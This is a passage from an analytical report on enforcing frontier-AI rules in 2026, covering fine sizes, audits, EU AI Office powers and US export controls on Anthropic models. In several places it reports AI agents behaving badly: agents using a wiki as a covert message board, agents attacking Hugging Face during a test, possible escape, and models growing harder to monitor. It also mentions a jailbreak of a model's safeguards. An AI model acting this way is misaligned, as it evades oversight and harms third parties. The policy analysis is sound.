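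The suspension never deters a developer from skipping the month-long test, because it only takes away the month that the developer gained. Any order to withdraw a model until the missing test is done has the same problem. A developer that refuses, gets caught and then runs the test is no worse off, apart from the embarrassment, than if it had run the test at the start, and it had some chance of not getting caught. To deter refusal, a suspension has to last longer than the delay the developer was trying to avoid. A ban in one region has to last longer still. If Europe provided a fifth of the new model's revenue, a month's ban there would cost the developer only $100 million.

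The second and third rows differ because the EU calculates its fine from the preceding year's turnover. If a company's revenue has tripled in a year, the 3% maximum is 1% of its current revenue. The probabilities cover both detection and enforcement. If the Commission has a 60% chance of discovering a breach and a 50% chance of then imposing a fine that survives in court, the developer has a 30% chance of paying. The fine is likely to be below the maximum because the Commission must keep it proportionate to the breach.

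Fines based on turnover affect companies very unevenly. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that the Act counts the turnover of the whole corporate group. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so it could face a fine of $6 billion over a model that earns little by itself. A new laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing could face a fine of at most €15 million.

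The gain from refusing could also be much larger than $500 million. Suppose a month's delay raises the chance of losing a market position worth $300 billion by one percentage point. The delay then has an additional expected cost of $3 billion, so even a guaranteed fine of $1.8 billion would be too small to deter refusal.

The state fines are hundreds of times too small to make a developer hold back a model, but they are roughly the right size to enforce duties to publish. If a transparency report costs $300,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine deters a developer from omitting it when the chance of being fined is above 30%. The chance could be much higher, because anyone can see that a report is missing. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their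 support suggests that they expected its duties to cost them little, or to cost their rivals more.

### Tying fines to training costs or gains

A fixed maximum fine becomes a weaker deterrent as the industry grows. One proposal for a British AI law would set the maximum at the cost of the computing used to train the company's largest model, whether or not the company had released it. This would work better than a maximum based on turnover for a company like Google, whose AI business is only one part of the group, and for a laboratory that has spent billions on training and earned almost nothing.

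If the largest model cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fine would deter a company from skipping the month-long test if the chance of being fined was above 50%. But the model could add $500 million *every month*, so the gain from refusing could soon exceed the fine. The regulator would also need to know how much computing the company had used, and most of that information would come from the company. For a specialized biology model that is cheap to train but could help someone make a weapon, the maximum fine would be far too low. The proposal suggests basing the fine on turnover in such cases.

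A fine can also depend on the gain. Article 99 lets authorities consider the money an offender made or saved by breaking the rules, although Article 101 doesn't mention this. A fine of four times the gain deters whenever it is more than 25% likely, however large the company is. The gain is hard to prove, because nobody can observe how much the company would have earned if it had released the model a month later.

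The British proposal also includes personal penalties for executives, modelled on the country's rules for banks, with bans from the industry and prison in extreme cases. A company can use a larger bonus to compensate an executive for a fine more easily than for a prison sentence. These penalties would need to cover only deliberate or reckless breaches, since executives who feared prison for honest mistakes might keep their products out of Britain.

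### Breaches that outsiders can't see

Many breaches happen inside the company. For example, no customer will notice if a developer skips a promised test of a model that only its own staff use. If the chance of punishment is 2%, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion, more than 40% of the developer's yearly revenue, to outweigh a gain of $500 million. If audits raised that chance to 30%, a fine of about $1.7 billion would be enough, just below the EU's maximum for this developer.

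Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

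But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that led to false readings in Gujarat. A yearly audit may also come months after a release. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own plan, so a careful audit of a weak plan will find nothing wrong. There may not be enough good auditors either. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the industry as "nascent" when it considered an earlier draft of SB 53, which would have delayed audits until 2030. The final law doesn't require audits.

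A developer can also refuse the audit. In Illinois the fine for a first refusal is at most $1 million, so raising the fines for violations an audit might uncover would achieve little unless the fine for refusal rose too. The EU avoids this problem by applying the same 3% maximum fine for denying the Commission access to a model as for breaking the rules.

Employees can reveal problems that auditors miss. Illinois, like California, forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. In California, other staff must rely on the general whistleblower law, and legislators removed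 contractors from the bill. New York's final law neither requires audits nor protects whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Whistleblowers also have to know that something is wrong. If a manager quietly narrows a test so that it can't find a danger, the staff may have nothing definite to report.

### Harm larger than the company's assets

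SB 53 is meant to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold. Victims can still sue under other laws, but as Shavell showed, a company can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and skipping a test adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Skipping the test adds $5 billion in expected harm, but the developer expects to lose only $250 million, because it can't lose more than its $50 billion in assets. If it gains $500 million by skipping the test, it will do so. A larger fine after the catastrophe would make no difference, since the company would already be bankrupt.

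A fine for skipping the test works better because it applies whether or not anything goes wrong. It has to outweigh the $500 million gain from skipping the test, not the $1 trillion harm. If the developer has a 50% chance of being fined, any fine above $1 billion is enough, and the developer can afford that.

Compulsory insurance could also help. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would charge about $5 billion more if the developer skipped the test, so the developer would run it. But no insurer is likely to offer that much cover. If the developer could buy only $20 billion of cover, skipping the test would add about $100 million to the premium. Together with the $250 million the developer already expected to lose, that makes $350 million, still less than the gain. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they have no past catastrophes of this kind to estimate the risk from.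 Insurance therefore suits serious accidents that insurers can afford to cover, such as a model damaging a client's computer systems.

### Weights that can't be recalled

Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect, but nobody can recall the copies, so a daily penalty would serve no purpose.

Regulators can respond by setting conditions that the developer must meet before release, but the state laws do little of this. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer may publish its safety report when it releases the model, so outsiders have no time to object beforehand. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's owners, offices and contact details, but no evidence about the model's safety. In Illinois, the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day,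 or $365,000 a year.

A stronger rule would require a developer to pass specified tests before release. But it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the regulator would need enough experts to judge the results quickly. It also wouldn't stop thieves from publishing stolen weights or developers in other countries from releasing their own. A determined developer could still publish a model before passing the tests and accept the penalty afterward.

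The company's finances matter more here than in other cases. A laboratory about to run out of money has little to lose from a fine, and publishing its weights might attract a buyer or preserve its work. A regulator could ask such a laboratory to hand over control of the weights, or to post a deposit, before it trains a dangerous model.

### Standards too vague to break

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". A vague rule gives developers less reason to comply, because a regulator may punish careful developers too. Officials may also hesitate to bring a case they could easily lose.

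Letting each developer write its own plan avoids some of this uncertainty, because the developer knows what it has promised. But a court can easily punish a developer for breaking a precise promise such as "We will not release a model that scores above 20% on this test", whereas "we will consider the results carefully" is nearly impossible to break. Bigger fines for breaking a plan could therefore lead developers to write vaguer ones.

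A developer can also change its plan. All three state laws require it to publish a major change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The developer could apparently drop a test from the plan, release the model the next day and publish its reasons almost a month later. This might not count as breaking the plan.

New York's law is slightly stricter on this point. California and Illinois ask how a developer "approaches" each risk, whereas New York asks it to describe *in detail* how it "handles" them. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write more specific rules. But precise rules go out of date as models change, and a developer may train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer. A regulator could keep some tests secret or change them often, although developers would then be less certain about how to comply.

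Precise rules are best suited to duties that stay useful even if the science changes, such as giving an outside evaluator access for a fixed number of days before release. Both sides can then tell whether the developer has obeyed without having to agree on how safe the model is.

### Federal pressure on the states

Developers have less reason to fear a state penalty if they expect the federal government to abolish it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, and the Commerce Department to make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as Alston & Bird pointed out.

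An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or the courts can override one, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws despite the order. The state's House approved it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

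The amendments that reduced New York's fines followed California's law, and California had cut its own maximum before the order existed, so the smaller fines are weak evidence of a concession to Washington. Federal pressure may have had more effect in states that never introduced a bill, but there would be no record of it there.

The state laws stay in force until Congress overrides them or a court rules against them, so the November 2026 elections could not end them on their own. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and will be able to override all three laws.

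If a developer sees a 40% chance that Congress or a court will remove a state penalty before it has to pay, its expected penalty falls by 40%. This hardly matters for a fine of $1 million, which was already too small to make anyone delay a model. It would matter much more if a state adopted fines as large as the EU's, which would also give developers a stronger reason to lobby Congress. A federal law aimed only at state AI statutes might still let states use more general laws, such as the public nuisance and unfair-practices laws that California used against OpenAI.

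## The European Union's powers over AI models and how companies have responded

Among the laws that bind frontier developers, only the EU AI Act allows fines large enough to make a big company hold back a model. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. This gap makes it possible to compare how developers behaved before and after the Commission gained that power.

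### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign in July 2025, gives developers a ready-made way to show that they meet duties the Act imposes whether or not they sign. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, describes the code's three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a developer keeps technical documentation up to date and passes information to companies that build on its model. Under the copyright chapter, it adopts a copyright policy, respects rights holders who have reserved their work, and handles complaints. These two chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models have "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers also set up a safety framework and identify how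 their models could cause such harm.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta could have made a similar choice. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already made clear that signatories could opt out of individual chapters.

Nobody can fine Meta for not signing the Code, but Meta must prove its compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to give more detailed answers. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which presumably helps companies that kept them. So most of the cost a company can be sure of if it refuses to sign is paperwork. If the paperwork cost Meta $20 million a year, that would be about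 0.01% of its revenue.

Meta did agree in July 2026 to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organizations had signed by the start of August. Writing for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) says the decision fits an approach to labelling that Meta announced in February 2024. This probably fits the pattern Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe in their work on treaties, since Meta accepted the code whose commitments were close to what it already did.

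Meta had still not signed the general-purpose AI code at the end of July 2026, days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By October it had a model, Muse Wonder, that it considered a match for ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). It kept Muse Wonder proprietary and published the weights of a less advanced model (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Publishing weights can exempt a developer from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk, so Meta can't use open weights to escape the safety duties on its most capable models.

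Refusing the Code has so far cost Meta nothing that outsiders can see.

### From questions to a recall

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and its powers increase in severity.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Letters to more than 30 companies in August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
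| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer | None |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92.

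*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train a model to pass them. The Commission chooses the outside experts and considers whether they have had contracts with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This avoids the arrangement in Gujarat and Illinois, where the company picks its own auditor.

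The Commission can hold a *structured dialogue* with a developer before demanding corrective measures under Article 93. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no need for further action, much as it does in competition cases. Schelling thought every threat needs an accompanying promise, and this procedure provides one, because an adequate commitment ends the matter. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer later breaks the commitment.

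A developer that refuses to provide information, give access or take a corrective measure risks a fine under Article 101. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These steps could take longer than a model stays on sale, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission order *interim measures* before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent and involve a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. If the Commission acted before the release, the developer could comply by delaying it, which is easier to secure than a recall.

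This shortcut may be open to challenge in court. Article 101 requires the Commission to write procedural rules for cases that could end in a fine but doesn't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted.

### Whether a company can ignore a "simple" request

The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title could be confusing because in EU competition cases, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. It must reply only when the Commission makes the request by formal decision.

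The Act makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 101, in the Commission's current text, lists failing to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine, separately from giving incorrect information. A developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a simple request can therefore be fined.

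Published accounts differ on the penalties for ignoring a request. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes simple requests that nobody has to answer, but that passage is about AI *systems*, the finished products built on models, for which the AI Office has separate powers. According to the same briefing, developers of models can be fined for ignoring a request. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignored requests, but the current text applies the ordinary 3% ceiling.

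The letters may add to the confusion. Article 91 requires them to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not the fine for not replying. A company that read only the letter might conclude that it was safest not to reply. The Commission could avoid this by mentioning both fines.

### August to December 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the letters on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August, so the briefing may have used the date of her post.

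The Commission sent letters to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some letters asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. According to the Mondaq briefing, others went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

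In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then said that the company had filed an incident report, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the Commission had received it. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks.

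On 11 September a journalist asked Regnier what the Commission could do about such incidents. He replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier named no model, set no deadline and did not say what a developer would have to do to avoid a recall. His remark reminded developers of the Commission's power but lacked the clear demand that made sanctions threats between states more likely to succeed.

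On 6 November the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with more questions about their recent incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

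These requests are a step before an investigation, though some news reports described them as one. In November Virkkunen still said the Commission could open investigations later. By early December no fine or corrective order against a model developer had become public. On 2 December the Commission sent new questions to Apple, Google and Meta, but these concerned "nudification" apps and came under the Digital Services Act.

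### What the threat changed

The best evidence that the threat worked is the response of companies that had kept away from the AI Office. They had been required to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but a year later more than 30 had neither published one nor joined the informal talks. The Commission then sent formal requests backed by the threat of fines, and by 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

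The new penalty may explain the replies, since the duty had stayed the same, but so may the letters themselves. In the Austrian licence-fee trial, receiving any letter had a much larger effect than the threat it contained. A small AI company in Asia may similarly have learned from its letter that the Commission knew it existed. Some of the silent companies may not have been in breach, because the Commission can't enforce the rules on models released before August 2025 until August 2027. A company could also reply without complying, and the Commission hasn't disclosed how many of these companies have since published a summary.

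The EU's access to models also improved. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in spring 2026 European officials depended on what companies volunteered. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model but had not agreed to provide access. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

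The order of events makes the cause of this success less clear. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission's powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In the same period, Virkkunen pointed out that access would become mandatory in August. If Anthropic made its offer because it expected to have to give access soon, the threat worked before the Commission could carry it out, as the theory of credible threats predicts. But Anthropic may instead have wanted to reassure European customers or to avoid looking less open than OpenAI, and the offer alone doesn't show which motive it had.

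Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but said the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A fine for failing to report can't make a developer disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, but a fine for poor monitoring could make it monitor its agents more closely.

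Comparing signatories with non-signatories shows little. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code and Meta did not, yet Borak lists models from all three in the hacking incidents that preceded the August letters. Three companies are too small a sample, and a developer that watches its agents closely and reports honestly will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the Commission has examined Meta more closely than the signatories, which was supposed to be the consequence of not signing. The only companies it is known to have questioned individually about their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. Christoph argued before August that visibly heavier scrutiny of non-signatories would give other developers a reason to sign. As long as the Commission keeps the names of recipients secret, a developer deciding whether to sign can't tell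 if refusing leads to heavier scrutiny.

### American retaliation and a small staff

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

A threat of retaliation changes the regulator's payoff in the refusal game. Suppose that by fining a developer, the Commission loses 2 units and gains 3 from later compliance, for a net gain of 1. A 25% chance of American tariffs that would do 8 units of harm adds 2 to the expected loss. The Commission would then lose 1 on balance by imposing the fine, and a developer that knows this can refuse. The threat of the same fine would still be credible against a French or Chinese company. The EU's threat is therefore weakest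 against American developers, which make most of the leading models.

However, the Commission fined Google after months of American complaints about EU digital rules, so it is evidently willing to bear some retaliation. The pressure may also ease. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report that the EU hopes Trump is weaker since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But an American president can impose some tariffs without Congress, and the next president might object to the fines just as much.

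The AI Office is also short of people. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The 34 compliance staff amount to roughly one for each company that received a letter in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

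With so few people, the AI Office could be swamped, as in Kleiman's car park example, if it tried to enforce the rules against many companies at once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The August letters went to many companies at once, which takes little work as long as the Commission only asks questions. If a dozen companies had refused to answer, the office would have struggled to bring a dozen cases.

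To help it find breaches, the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other developers' models. Those companies are well placed to notice missing documentation and have a commercial reason to complain about it.

### Postponed duties and untested law

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law, postponed many duties on high-risk AI systems. It delayed those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028, but did not change the rules for general-purpose models. The official reasons were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, but developers may still infer that lobbying can delay a duty.

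According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the same law also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms. In these areas, the office can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties, which keep growing until a company complies. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, notes that this authority covers AI features in services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta avoided the Code by not signing it, but these powers apply to the company as long as it offers those features to Europeans.

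The Act may not cover the incidents that caused the most alarm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court rejected this reading, the Commission could still punish poor safety work on a released model, but a developer could run a dangerous model internally with little to fear from the Commission. Until a court decides, a developer might reasonably discount the penalty for such an incident by a third or a half.

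### Keeping a model out of Europe

Developers can also avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe, which is a partial form of exit. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act. By early December 2026, no clear case had emerged of a developer withholding a frontier model because of the Commission's new powers. Such cases could be hard to spot, since companies often release products in stages anyway, and in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

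If Europe provides a fifth of a new model's revenue, delaying the release only there costs a fifth as much as delaying it everywhere. A developer that needed a month to run a test for the Commission could therefore sell the model elsewhere in the meantime. This would protect only European users from an untested product. Europeans would still face some of the danger, since an agent that escapes from an American data centre can attack a European website even if it isn't sold in Europe.

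A developer can also threaten to withhold a model to put pressure on the Commission, because European businesses would complain about losing it. That threat has to be credible too, and it is less credible if competitors would keep selling in Europe. If OpenAI withdrew its best model and Anthropic did not, OpenAI would lose European customers to Anthropic. The Commission would have more reason to worry if several developers withheld their models together.

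European companies can weaken this threat by preparing for it. Cornelißen advises them to treat the loss of a model as a business risk and to design software so that they can easily switch suppliers. If more companies did this, a recall would do less damage in Europe, and developers would have to take the Commission's power to order recalls more seriously.

### Fines now or dialogue first

Before August, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. In a letter that Soares quotes, they argued that the system's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet, whose organization was among the signatories, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. By her count, that period ends in early February 2027.

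Evidence from other fields gives this argument some support. In Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, punishing early is most valuable because the most cases are still to come. American paper mills responded when a neighbouring mill was fined, but showed no detectable response to formal notices. The AI Office's letters are more like notices than fines.

Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell issued a second open letter in November. They asked EU leaders to follow the requests for information by using the full range of EU powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop its own ways to check what developers report about their models, such as the amount of computing used. Without such checks, fines would fall mainly on developers that reported their breaches honestly.

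The Commission prefers to begin with what an official called a "constructive dialogue". Virkkunen said that its first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can come later. This approach is close to responsive regulation. Dialogue suits an understaffed office that is still learning how these models work. A binding commitment could also change a developer's conduct sooner than a fine that the developer contests in court for years. And if the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's first fine, developers would take the next threat less seriously.

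The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Christoph points out that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. On that timetable, the lack of AI fines by December 2026 is unsurprising, but a continued lack of announced proceedings well into 2027 would be harder to explain.

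The Commission could reduce the risk of an early defeat by starting with a breach that anyone can check, such as a missing summary of training data or an unanswered request, because it would not have to prove that a model was dangerous. The choice of company would matter as much. A fine on a small European developer would not bring a threat of tariffs from Washington, so OpenAI or Meta could learn very little from it about what the Commission would do to them.

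## The United States government's orders to AI companies in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration forced one of the world's most capable AI models off the market in a single day, although the United States has no law written to give officials the power to recall a model. The European Commission had that legal power by early December 2026 but had not used it.

### A review that companies could decline

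On its first day in office, the administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI developers submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive dates the administration's change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

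On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing such models. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials had been arguing about how restrictive and mandatory the review should be, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

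The version Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The tests used to decide this are classified. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part doesn't authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer could decline the review without breaking any rule. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so in June the review didn't yet exist.

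### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyberdefence. The company says the government helped test Fable's safeguards beforehand and explicitly approved the release.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials that users could *jailbreak* Fable (get around its safeguards). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

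Officials spent much of 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between about half a dozen senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a general one. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat, but the models stayed up.

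At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

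The government's afternoon request to withdraw Fable was an attempt at compellence, and it failed. The request came with a deadline but, by Anthropic's account, no explanation. The government then imposed export controls as a sanction for the refusal. The controls made a clear demand and threatened a legal penalty for violating them, and that threat secured compliance within five hours without a prosecution.

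Anthropic may also have misjudged how determined the officials were, which is one of the conditions under which Drezner expects sanctions. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory approval of AI models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of how firmly the company refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had dismissed the problem as not a real issue, while a source close to the company said Anthropic never refused to resolve it.

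The controls lasted 18 days. For a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, whose newest model adds 10% to that, losing the model for 18 days would cost roughly $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for a violation. The controls also avoided the weakness of a regional ban, because Anthropic lost its sales of the model everywhere.

### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

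The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick named three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes his warning that Commerce could reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The warning gives Anthropic a reason to keep its commitments, but that reason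 is weakened because Commerce could cite changed circumstances even if the company kept them all.

It is hard to tell how much safety the government obtained. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also read Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted.

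Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. These commitments could matter more than the filter because they apply to future models. But the company presents some of them as a continuation of nearly two years of testing with the government, so not all of them can be attributed to the sanction.

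The White House says that about two weeks before the order, it threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that an organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic withdrew its access without any such threat. If officials did make the threat, it may have worked without leaving a sanction on record, but a researcher who relied on their account could be crediting them with a decision Anthropic made by itself.

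### The request to OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, while Fable was still offline.

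OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 companies that took part. OpenAI publicly objected that the arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default", but it complied. It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

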